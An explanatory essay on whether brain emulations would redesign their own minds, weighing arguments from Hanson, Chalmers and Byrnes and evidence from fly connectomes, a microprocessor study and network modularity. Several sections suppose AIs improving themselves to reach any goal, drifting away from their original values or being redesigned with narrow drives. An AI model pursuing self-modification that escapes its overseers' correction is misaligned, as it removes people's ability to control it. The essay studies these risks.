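# Whether AI systems modelled on human brains would radically modify themselves

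## The claim and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a person's brain in fine detail, building a computer model of it, and running the model. Some writers hold that an AI made this way would not rebuild its own mind, because brains are too complex and interconnected to redesign, and that its values would therefore stay roughly human.

Suppose a company scans an engineer's brain and starts up the emulation. She remembers her childhood and goes back to work. The company then gives her write access to her simulated brain, so she can change the strength of any connection, delete a region or add a new one. If the claim is right, she will change rather little. She may make herself more alert before a deadline, but she will not rebuild the way she learns or reasons, or the mechanisms that make her want things. A century later, she will still care about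 much the same things as other people do.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the evidence on whether an emulation would radically modify itself is indirect. Much of it comes from neuroscience, and much of the rest from disputed analogies with software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people working directly on brain emulation at under 500 worldwide, and does not cover personality preservation.

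### From exact copies to loose imitations

The standard account of emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulation is a software model built from a scan of a particular brain and faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Other writers call this an upload, and the economist Hanson calls it an em in *The Age of Em* (2016).

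Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, apart from how the states are labelled. A program that had learned to answer the engineer's email in her style might pass for a while as a simulation of her, but it would contain no copy of her mind for anyone to edit. An emulation of her would contain her whole mind, including its tangles.

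Brains probably fail the strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial difference grows until the two histories diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. No one could then distinguish the emulation's history from one that the original might have lived. The engineer and her emulation will behave differently from the first day, but that alone doesn't show that her values have changed.

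The roadmap's most relevant hypothesis for self-modification is that builders need a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change state, but don't need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. Hanson, interviewed by Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, compared the job to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some functional understanding is necessary, if only to tell which data matter. But people could still run a mind well before they can explain it. In that case, an emulated engineer who opened her own files would find an enormous table of connections with no notes on what any of them is for.

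AI systems can be modelled on human brains with varying fidelity. The most exact is an emulation of one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being any particular person. Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic or brain-like AI, is less exact because engineers build it on principles learned from brains without copying any one brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of LIDA, an architecture in which many small specialised processes compete for the system's attention, based on a psychological theory of human attention. Ordinary artificial neural networks are the least exact, since they keep little more than simplified neurons and learning rules.

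The species-generic case is hard to classify. It belongs with emulations in terms of complexity, since its wiring would be as hard to untangle as the engineer's, but it is closer to brain-inspired AI in terms of values, because the scan would not carry over any particular person's concerns. The distinction matters in practice. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) records the worry that a looser copy may lack the safeguards of an exact one.

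### A ladder of changes

Self-modification means any change a mind makes to its own workings other than through ordinary learning. These changes differ greatly in depth, and much of the disagreement about emulations comes from failing to distinguish them. The engineer might undergo the following changes, listed from shallowest to deepest, starting with learning itself.

- Learning. She studies Portuguese, and her simulated synapses change by the same rules that governed them in her skull. This is not self-modification at all.
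- Running faster. She moves to better hardware and lives through a thousand days while one passes outside. Hanson calls an emulation at this speed a kilo-em. She has more time to think, with the same mind.
- Copying. The company starts a second instance of her, with the same memories and habits, and the two diverge from then on. Copying raises hard questions about identity. The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man called Dave whose biological brain survives the scan, and asks whether the digital Dave is Dave too. Whatever the answer, the design of the mind is the same in both.
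- A tweak. She raises the level of a simulated stimulant, or turns down her sensitivity to boredom. A tweak is a small adjustment to an existing setting of an emulated brain that leaves its design as it was. Hanson's scenario includes about a thousand useful ones.
- Added capacity. She attaches a larger working memory, or grows extra simulated cortex alongside her own.
- Redesign. She replaces the rule by which her synapses strengthen, or rebuilds the circuits that decide what she finds rewarding.

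Self-modification is radical when she changes the design of her learning, reasoning or motivation. Redesign therefore counts, while speed, copying and tweaks do not. Added capacity may or may not count, depending on what she adds and how she connects it. Adding a module that takes over her planning would be radical, but adding a bigger memory store that she consults as she now consults a notebook would not. Sotala and Yampolskiy think a person could extend her brain with more of the same basic architecture, integrate it gradually, and perhaps stay roughly human with her original values. She could also connect her brain to programs quite unlike a brain, which might substantially change how the original part works.

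Whether a modification counts as radical depends on whether it changes the design, regardless of how large its effect is. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that fairly small brain injuries sometimes cause major changes in human behaviour, and a badly chosen tweak might have a similar effect. The engineer could become a very different person without radically modifying herself, so the absence of redesign is not enough to show that values will remain stable.

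### Value drift and changes of mind

A change in a person's values isn't always bad. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. If an emulated addict edited away the craving, she would be changing her desires to satisfy a desire about them, and most people would call that a success.

Value drift, by contrast, is a change in what a mind ultimately cares about that it did not intend and would have rejected beforehand. Suppose the engineer turns up her absorption in work to meet a deadline and never turns it back down. Five years later she no longer cares what happens to her sister. She did not intend this, and she would have left the setting alone if she had known the result. The definition is based on her judgment before the change because afterwards she no longer misses what she lost.

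Hanson expects emulations to prefer peace to excitement as they get older, much as people do. This mellowing is not drift, because although nobody aims at it, few people would reject it beforehand. The word "ultimately" also excludes changes in values that are not basic. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes basic values from values that follow from them in particular circumstances. An emulation may come to rate the interests of other emulations more highly than flesh-and-blood people do because its circumstances have changed, even though it still has the same basic value as its original, its own survival.

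How much reflection should count as "beforehand" is harder to settle. The engineer might refuse a change on first hearing and accept it after a month of informed thought. Some philosophers and AI researchers would go by what a person would want if she knew more and thought faster, but Sotala and Yampolskiy note that there may be several valid ways to work that out, with no objective grounds for choosing one. Some cases will stay undecided, but the case of the sister can be settled.

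### Why an exception would matter

Interest in the claim comes largely from an older argument about runaway self-improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Everitt and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting an AI to improve itself, which is that doing so makes its final goal easier to reach, whatever that goal is. Good's conclusion therefore requires systems that can and will produce better minds. If an AI is to do this by improving its own mind, it must be one that can and will rewrite itself.

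Emulations look like an exception. Chalmers asks whether people will create human-level AI by an "extendible method", meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can improve a learning algorithm, but emulation is "not obviously extendible", because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same person. He compares it to ordinary reproduction, since having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. He still thinks emulation would probably lead to an extendible method, either through the work of fast emulated researchers or through what people learn from studying emulations. He also allows that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent.

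The exception can hold even if the engineer improves herself somewhat. Good's argument depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Chalmers considers a case where it does not, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, intelligence would level off at a little over a fifth above its starting point. An emulation whose early edits worked well but whose later ones brought smaller and smaller gains in this way would improve and then stop.

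### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for the claim runs like this:

1. Human brains are too complex for anyone to redesign, their owners included.
2. No one can change the parts of a brain separately.
3. A human-like mind would not want to risk redesigning itself.
4. Without radical self-modification, an emulation's values stay roughly human.

The premise about separate parts concerns modularity, the degree to which someone can change or replace one part of a system without disturbing the others. This premise strengthens the one about complexity but is distinct from it, because a very complicated machine may still have parts that a mechanic can replace one at a time.

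The premises come from more than one school of thought. Hanson, who thinks emulations allow no more than "a limited set of tweaks", best represents the first. Chalmers comes closest to the fourth, since he expects emulated and enhanced humans to have the same basic values as their human sources. Hanson's forecast is hard to reconcile with the fourth, because his emulations "reject many of the values we hold dear". He also says that their lives would differ from ours about as much as ours differ from those of our farming and foraging ancestors. Whether they count as "roughly human" depends on how broadly one reads "roughly", and people who take comfort from the argument usually read it too narrowly to include Hanson's emulations.

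Complexity and interdependence are reasons to think that an emulation *could not* remake itself, while aversion to risk is a reason to think that it *would not*. On Chalmers's account, someone has the capacity to do something if they will do it given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. If the engineer lacks the capacity to redesign herself, more motivation will not help. If she has the capacity but is unwilling, a change of mind or a new employer is enough.

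The claim that emulations could not radically modify themselves covers every emulation, but it may not stay true. Hanson rests his limit on the fact that complex brains "remain poorly understood", and understanding can improve, perhaps quickly if thousands of fast emulations are working on it. The claim that they would not do so can remain true however much neuroscience advances, but it has to hold for nearly every emulation. Chalmers notes that a single system that greatly valued making more intelligent successors might be enough to set off Good's process, at least if it came first. A population with millions of copies has many chances to include one reckless person. Either claim, if true, would be enough to rule out radical self-modification. Both need the fourth premise to reach any conclusion about values, and the argument has no substitute for that premise.

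The main objection to the complexity premise is that an emulation could test edits on copies of itself and restore the copies when an edit failed. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that this might let it find improvements it does not understand. They also think that workable, drastic improvements may be hard to find, since brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. *The Age of Em* (2016), the Bayesian Investor blog's review of Hanson's book, questions the premise itself, ranking the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence among the book's most uncertain assumptions. The main objection to the interdependence premise comes from Smigrodzki (2016), who argues in *sciam blog article*, a reply to Hanson on a futurist mailing list, that the cortex is highly modular and most likely runs a fairly uniform algorithm throughout.

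The objection to the premise about motive is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so even a cautious mind has a reason to risk modifying itself, though it also has a reason to protect its existing goals. The objection to the premise about values is that a population's values can change without anyone editing a mind. If employers keep copying the workers who do not mind being copied or deleted, most minds will eventually share that attitude.

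## Neural complexity as a barrier to redesign

Hanson begins his argument for the complexity premise by comparing brain emulation to moving a program to a new computer, which a technician can do without knowing how the program works. He gives a physical reason to think brains can be copied this way, in a passage of his book that Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the features of a cell that carry signals should be largely independent of everything else in the tissue, and a model can leave the rest out, as artificial ears and eyes already do. Once scientists know how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, they can model every cell in a scan and connect the models as the scan shows, and the result should behave like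 the brain. Hanson expects the science of cells to take at most a thousand years.

An emulated engineer with such a copy could change any part of it but would rarely know which changes would help, and most changes would do nothing or break something. Programmers at a bank face the same problem when they maintain software from the 1970s that several generations of programmers have patched, and the brain is a far older system. Hanson therefore expects no more than tweaks.

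In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson argues that complex systems, such as old programs, become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment. He therefore expects a brain emulation to fall behind younger ones within a few centuries of subjective time, and to retire. An emulation that could redesign itself would presumably repair this inflexibility first, so his forecast depends on the premise that brains are too complex to redesign.

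The comparison with old software suggests at most that redesigning a brain-like AI would be difficult. Banks do change their old programs, slowly and at great expense, and occasionally replace one entirely after working out what it has to do. It is also unclear how much a brain resembles a bank's software.

### The exchange with Smigrodzki

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a debate on the futurist mailing list, Hanson (2016) asked Smigrodzki to imagine trying to abstract one generic financial program from dozens of decades-old programs that all do roughly the same job. Only the object code (the machine instructions that a computer runs) survives, without the source code that programmers wrote and could read. Hanson thought this would be very hard, and that abstracting a generic brain from particular human brains would be hard for the same reason.

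Smigrodzki answered that brains should be easier to redesign than the financial code. Programmers wrote that code explicitly, in many languages and styles, and it doesn't organise itself. Human brains share a basic design. Each grows from basic principles that act on generic hardware and a person's experiences, and he thought these principles were orders of magnitude smaller than the structures they produce. Building a generic human mind would require only the principles. Old code comes with a few programmers' remarks at best, whereas whole scientific disciplines describe the brain, and they will have advanced a great deal by the time anyone can emulate a person. He also pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which can move a limb with a few hundred electrodes while bypassing large parts of the brain's own machinery for movement.

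Hanson conceded little, replying that plenty of software learns, so one could imagine dozens of old statistical programs instead and have the same problem. He said Smigrodzki did not know whether the brain works on a few principles alone or also needs masses of further detail, or whether all its parts use the same "language". He also argued that one result with the electrodes did not show that brains are any more modular than programs. Hanson added that people do try to make old software young again by refactoring, which means tidying a program's structure without changing what it does, but they have only limited success.

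Hanson was right that Smigrodzki had assumed without showing that the number of principles is small. But by switching to statistical programs, Hanson concedes more than he admits. In a program that learns, the learning procedure is separate from what the program has learned, and a person can change the procedure without understanding what was learned. Engineers routinely change the training method for artificial neural networks from one version to the next, though they can't say what most of a network's billions of learned numbers mean. They can do this because people wrote the method. Anyone who wants to do the same for a brain must first work out its learning method from the finished organ.

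### Wiring and design

How hard redesign would be depends on the kind of complexity. One kind is the number of neurons and connections. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons according to The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain*, or 86 billion by other counts. Nobody has counted the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, but estimates usually start at around 100 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues report 523 million synapses among about 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or about 4,400 per neuron. At that rate a human brain would have about 370 trillion synapses. This is probably too many, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few incoming connections.

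The instructions for growing a brain are much shorter than a list of its connections. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and since there are four possible letters, each takes two bits to record. That comes to about 775 megabytes for the brain and the rest of the body together. Picking out one neuron among 85 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list that gave only the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would fill about 450 terabytes, more than half a million times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to hold such a list, and instead contains rules for growing various kinds of neuron, connecting them roughly and altering the connections with use. The remaining details depend on chance and experience.

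This is why people might come to understand the design even if they never understand the wiring. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to specify everything else in the brain and body, so Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithms can have at most hundreds or a few thousand separate working parts, few enough for scientists to work through. He pictures the result as an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables. A particular person's beliefs, memories and desires would be stored alongside it in giant tables of numbers that nobody can read. If he is right, the engineer could study the design in her files even though she couldn't decipher the beliefs, memories and desires accumulated over her lifetime.

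A short design can still be hard to decipher. Hanson told Smigrodzki that object code is often much longer than its source, and knowing that a short source exists does not help anyone recover it. Scientists have the full text of the human genome, but it is a recipe for growing tissue, and no passage sets out a learning algorithm. To find one, they would have to trace how genes affect proteins, how proteins affect cells, and how cells affect circuits. Even very small circuits can be hard to explain. Byrnes says that, according to a book whose account he hasn't checked, researchers have spent decades studying the wiring of a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach, and still cannot fully explain how it works.

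### A test on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system whose design people already know. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had stripped the casing from the chip, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. That tracing and the known behaviour of a single transistor made it possible to simulate the chip well enough to run classic games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They had a complete wiring diagram, the state of every transistor at every moment, and the freedom to destroy any part, a combination no one has ever had for a brain.

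One standard method in neuroscience is to damage a part of the brain and see what stops working. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied this method to a chip, removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other few hundred mattered for some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs still does some simple job, such as part of an addition, so it would be misleading to call it a Donkey Kong transistor.

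Other methods were misleading in other ways. Physiologists look for cells that respond to light, so Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found several that tracked it closely, though none they examined had a direct role in producing it. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, though the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test of which regions influence which got some links right and missed others. A search for patterns across the whole chip correctly picked out its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this explained little. None of these methods showed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on a few registers and stores the result, which is what an engineering student learns.

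The study is good evidence that complete data about a system's parts, which an emulation would give its owner, do not reveal the system's design on their own. It is much weaker evidence that the design cannot be worked out. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and they recorded the chip only while it was starting up. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with their point, but that one group's failure did not mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools. Terrence Sejnowski objected in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that a brain has no separate software and rewires itself whenever it learns, so methods that suit one system need not suit the other. That objection is fair, but many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand.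 For instance, it has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron.

Jonas and Kording say they would have learned much more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also think a correct guess about its structure would have been fairly easy to test. An emulated brain would be easier to study than a living one in both respects, because a researcher could feed a circuit any input she chose and restart it from the same state as often as she liked. The engineer who wanted to understand herself would face a hard research problem, but she would have far better access to the brain she was studying than any neuroscientist has had.

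### Whether understanding has to come first

Hanson's argument requires people to copy a brain before they understand it. Byrnes doubts that they can, mainly because they couldn't diagnose a copy that failed. If the first model produced only noise, a team that didn't know what a circuit was supposed to do couldn't tell whether the cause was a missing molecule, a wrong synaptic strength or a scan that lacked the necessary detail. A team that knew the circuit's function could work out what was missing and whether it mattered, and might find a simpler substitute.

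His examples show how much a study of individual cells could overlook. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes. This behaviour is simple to describe, but researchers needed about twenty years to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. In the model that finally worked, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs. Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours after they ate it. A new taste sets off two molecular processes in neurons of the insular cortex, which take 3 and 8 hours to wind down. Researchers who assumed those cells depend only on the last few seconds of input would be unable to make sense of their data.

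Byrnes also compares the task to simulating a chip. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, an arcade game from 1972, at its proper speed if the program simulates every transistor. People who play old games on new machines generally use emulators whose developers understood what the chip does and reproduced that instead. Jonas and Kording's transistor-level simulator was also too slow to play the games for any reasonable time.

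The comparison damages Hanson's case less than it seems to. The simulated 6502 was a copy made from parts, and it worked, though slowly. Whether a copied brain would also be slow depends on how much detail each neuron needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 100 trillion operations a second. A single modern graphics processor can calculate that fast, but it has only a fraction of the memory required. If the slow molecular processes in Byrnes's examples matter, the simulation would need more computation and there would be more to measure. The stronger point in Byrnes's favour is that the people who copied the chip had only one kind of part to characterise and knew exactly how it behaved, whereas nobody is close to that with neurons.

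If Byrnes is right, complexity would be a much weaker barrier to redesign. In the route he describes, researchers map a brain's wiring, work out its algorithms, go back to measure whatever the scan lacked, and only then run an emulation. The company that started up the engineer would already have a readable account of how minds like hers learn and come to want things. He expects people to experiment with it, perhaps by training a mind with ten times as many cortical neurons, or one whose only innate drive is to raise a company's share price. Byrnes would much prefer an unreadable copy that breaks when anyone tampers with it, because people could then run many fast copies of someone clever and kind without being able to turn them into something worse. He doesn't expect that option to be available.

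Understanding how a mind works would help a great deal in making a better one, but it would not immediately show how to do so. It would also help more with building new minds than with rebuilding existing ones. Byrnes's example of the larger cortex involves training a new mind from the start. The engineer's memories were formed by the learning rules she was born with, and even on Byrnes's account they remain tables of unreadable numbers, so a new rule might make them meaningless. She could therefore find it much easier to design a successor than to redesign herself.

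Even if copying did come first, the ignorance that Hanson relies on might not last. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents emulations mainly as a tool for discovering how brains compute, so that people can use the same solutions elsewhere. Hanson could reply that the ignorance doesn't have to last long, since he roughly projects in *The Age of Em* that the era of emulations will last only a year or two. But he also expects the typical emulation to run at a thousand times human speed, which would give emulated neuroscientists one or two thousand subjective years to study the brain, with perfect access to it. Experiments on emulated tissue would speed up to match, unlike those on living tissue.

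### How far emulation has got by late 2026

No one has emulated an animal's brain well enough to satisfy either Hanson or Byrnes. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for emulation that includes a complete and accurate wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear as they do in a living brain, and the interacting chemical systems that adjust how neurons respond. In 2025 they scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

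The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the complete wiring of about ten worms. Models that join a simulated nervous system to a simulated body now reproduce some basic behaviours. But the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and they are too slow to capture much of the neurons' activity. Byrnes, who says he doesn't know this work well, believes that no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

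Work on the fruit fly offers the best support for the idea that a brain can be copied without being understood. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same settings, and that a connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. The model is crude, but stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons activates the feeding circuit, and it also reproduces the neural response behind grooming. Mineault cautions that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and drives much of what a fly does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The method may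 therefore work much less well for people.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that finds its way to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The program passes signals between the brain model and the jointed body every 15 milliseconds. Only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, have any effect, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. Controllers trained to imitate real flies handle the details of walking. The visual system runs but has little influence on behaviour, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The team knew which descending neurons to use because years of earlier experiments had shown what they do, so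 that part of the success came from understanding, as Byrnes would expect.

Lifelike behaviour is a poor test of a copied brain. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The model walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the model is, in their words, "biologically meaningless". This strengthens Byrnes's worry about failed copies. A team that doesn't know how a brain works must judge a copy mostly by comparing it with the brain's behaviour and recorded activity, and a flexible enough interface can produce the right behaviour even when the copy is wrong.

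In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. It is the largest brain map so far, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, which the 2024 model lacked. Enthusiasts soon had versions of it playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained on a single track and made little use of visual input. Even a perfect map of this kind leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell.

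Nothing comparable exists for mammals. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers had reconstructed in detail by autumn 2025 was the cubic millimetre of visual cortex mentioned earlier, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons for errors. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons at once, or 1 per cent of the total. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. In 2012 Dharmendra Modha simulated more than 500 billion neurons, far more than a human brain contains, but the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time, according to The Scientist. Size was never the main difficulty, though, and feasibility tests on this scale do not reproduce any real person's wiring.

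Some researchers are trying to model the brain without copying its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The plan's usefulness and feasibility are still in doubt. A model that learned to predict brain activity this way would be a simulation, not an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Its builders would have chosen its architecture and training method, so they could change both without first deciphering a brain.

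## Modularity: changing one part of a brain without upsetting the rest

A driver can replace a car's battery without knowing how the engine works, because the battery connects to the rest of the car at just two terminals. If the parts of a brain had similarly simple connections, the engineer could improve parts of herself that she only half understood. Otherwise, she might work out exactly what a circuit does, improve it, and find that many other circuits had relied on its old behaviour.

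Smigrodzki's remark that the cortex is highly modular doesn't settle which of these she would find, because people use "modular" in three senses, and a brain could be modular in one sense but not the others.

### Coupled parts, mental faculties and clusters

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon observed that most complex systems are made of parts within parts, as cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. He called such a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. A person can then study or adjust one part for a while, treating the others as fixed. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the links between parts matter less, because their effects are nonlinear and hard to predict. For example, the wire from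 a thermostat carries very little current, yet it turns a furnace on and off. Simon also noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over great distances. Two regions at opposite ends of the cortex may therefore depend on each other more than on the tissue next to them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" to mean a mental faculty that is typically fast, automatic and confined to one subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Above all, a module is encapsulated, meaning that it uses only its inputs and its own stored information. For example, in a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after a person has measured them, because her visual system doesn't use what she has just learned.

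Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that reasoning is not. Anything a person knows may bear on what she should believe next, so a system that forms beliefs needs access to all of it. If he was right, the engineer would find natural units in her perception and language, but few in the reasoning that she would have to change in a radical self-modification. Some later philosophers, notably Peter Carruthers, hold that the whole mind is modular. But Carruthers uses a looser definition, which allows modules to draw on some outside information and share neural circuitry. A mind made of such modules could still be very hard to edit.

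Researchers who map wiring usually mean clusters, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to outsiders. The standard measure, Q, is the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share that chance would put there. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) gives a general form:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m)

The sum runs over all i and j in the same group. A_ij is 1 if neurons i and j share a connection and 0 if they don't, k_i is the number of connections neuron i has, and m is the number of connections in the whole network. The term k_i k_j / 2m is how many connections i and j would share on average if someone rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections the same. *Modularity and community structure in networks* explains why the comparison with chance is necessary. Otherwise, one could eliminate connections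 between groups by putting every neuron in one group, which would reveal nothing about the network's structure.

In a network of two triangles joined by a single line, six of the seven lines lie inside a triangle. Chance would put half of them there, so Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. With two equal groups Q can't exceed 0.5, but with many groups it can approach 1. Strongly clustered networks typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, but grouping algorithms will also split a completely random network into groups. Human brains do have clusters within clusters, as *Network architectures supporting learnability* reports.

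### Why a cluster need not be a spare part

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built small artificial networks to find out how clustered a network must be before its clusters do separate jobs. Each network had two groups of 100 neurons, fully connected within the group. Of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the groups, they included a fraction p, which in this design makes Q equal to (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one group's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other group's digit if one was odd and one was even. The groups could divide the work by each identifying its own digit and sending the other only whether that digit was odd or even.

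At a Q of 0.35, almost the score of the two triangles, the groups showed little or no specialisation on any of three tests. In one test, Béna and Goodman froze a trained group and retrained only its last few connections, to see whether it could report its own digit better than the other group's. On two of the tests, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which leaves about 100 of 10,000 connections in each direction between the groups. They conclude that a wiring diagram is not enough to show how a brain divides into working parts.

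These are toy networks whose groups needed to exchange only a single bit, so the threshold may differ for harder tasks. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reports later experiments in which groups specialised more when they had few neurons to spare and when each received its own input. Eyes and ears send their signals along separate pathways, so the results are consistent with specialised sensory regions. They give less reason to expect separate parts deeper in the brain, where the signals mix.

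Clusters can also exist for reasons unrelated to function. Long connections use space and energy, and *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* names saving wire as one possible reason why neurons form local groups. In epilepsy surgery, surgeons sometimes disconnect a diseased hemisphere and leave it in the skull. The hemisphere loses contact with the rest of the cortex and can no longer do its normal work, but *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* reports that its activity is still more closely correlated within the usual networks than between them.

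Someone who inspected the engineer's neurons one at a time could make the opposite mistake and miss divisions that are really there. In many artificial networks, single neurons respond to mixtures of features and seem to have no particular job, which makes the whole network look tangled. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) proposes a way of dividing such networks into parts, then tests each candidate part by disabling it to see whether this removes one function and how much it damages others. Only tests that change one part and measure the effect on the rest bear directly on what the engineer could safely edit.

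### The two watchmakers

Simon gave a reason to expect complex systems to be modular even when nobody designed them. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora joins ten parts into a unit that holds together, then ten of those units into a larger one, then ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 + 10 + 1), and an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

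Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 pieces undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora completes a ten-piece assembly with probability 0.99^10, about 90 per cent. Simon worked out that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Course notes from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with spotting an error in the calculation, though it changes the answer by only a factor of two. Simon had compared the work each man loses to an interruption, about 100 pieces for Tempus and 5 for Hora, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten pieces.

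The average number of additions needed for an unbroken run of n is (0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01. Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Hora needs about 10.6 for each assembly, or roughly 1,170 for the watch. At one piece a second, Tempus would need 27 days of continuous work and Hora 20 minutes.

Hora's watch is also much easier to alter. Tempus has to start again to change one part, while Hora reopens the unit that contains it, the larger unit around that, and the watch itself, which takes about 32 additions.

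Simon concluded that evolution reaches complex forms much faster if there are stable intermediate ones along the way, though he didn't take his own figure seriously as an estimate for biology. Carruthers similarly argues that a mind built up in small steps must consist of parts that selection could modify separately. Critics reply that parts of a body often can't be modified separately. For example, an animal can't easily evolve a different number of lungs, because the mechanisms that produce two lungs depend on those that make the body symmetrical. The way brains grow also seems to prevent one area from changing size independently of the others.

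The parable is about whether parts hold together, and even stable parts may not work independently. If Hora swaps a unit for one that runs a little faster, the watch will tell the wrong time even if the new unit fits.
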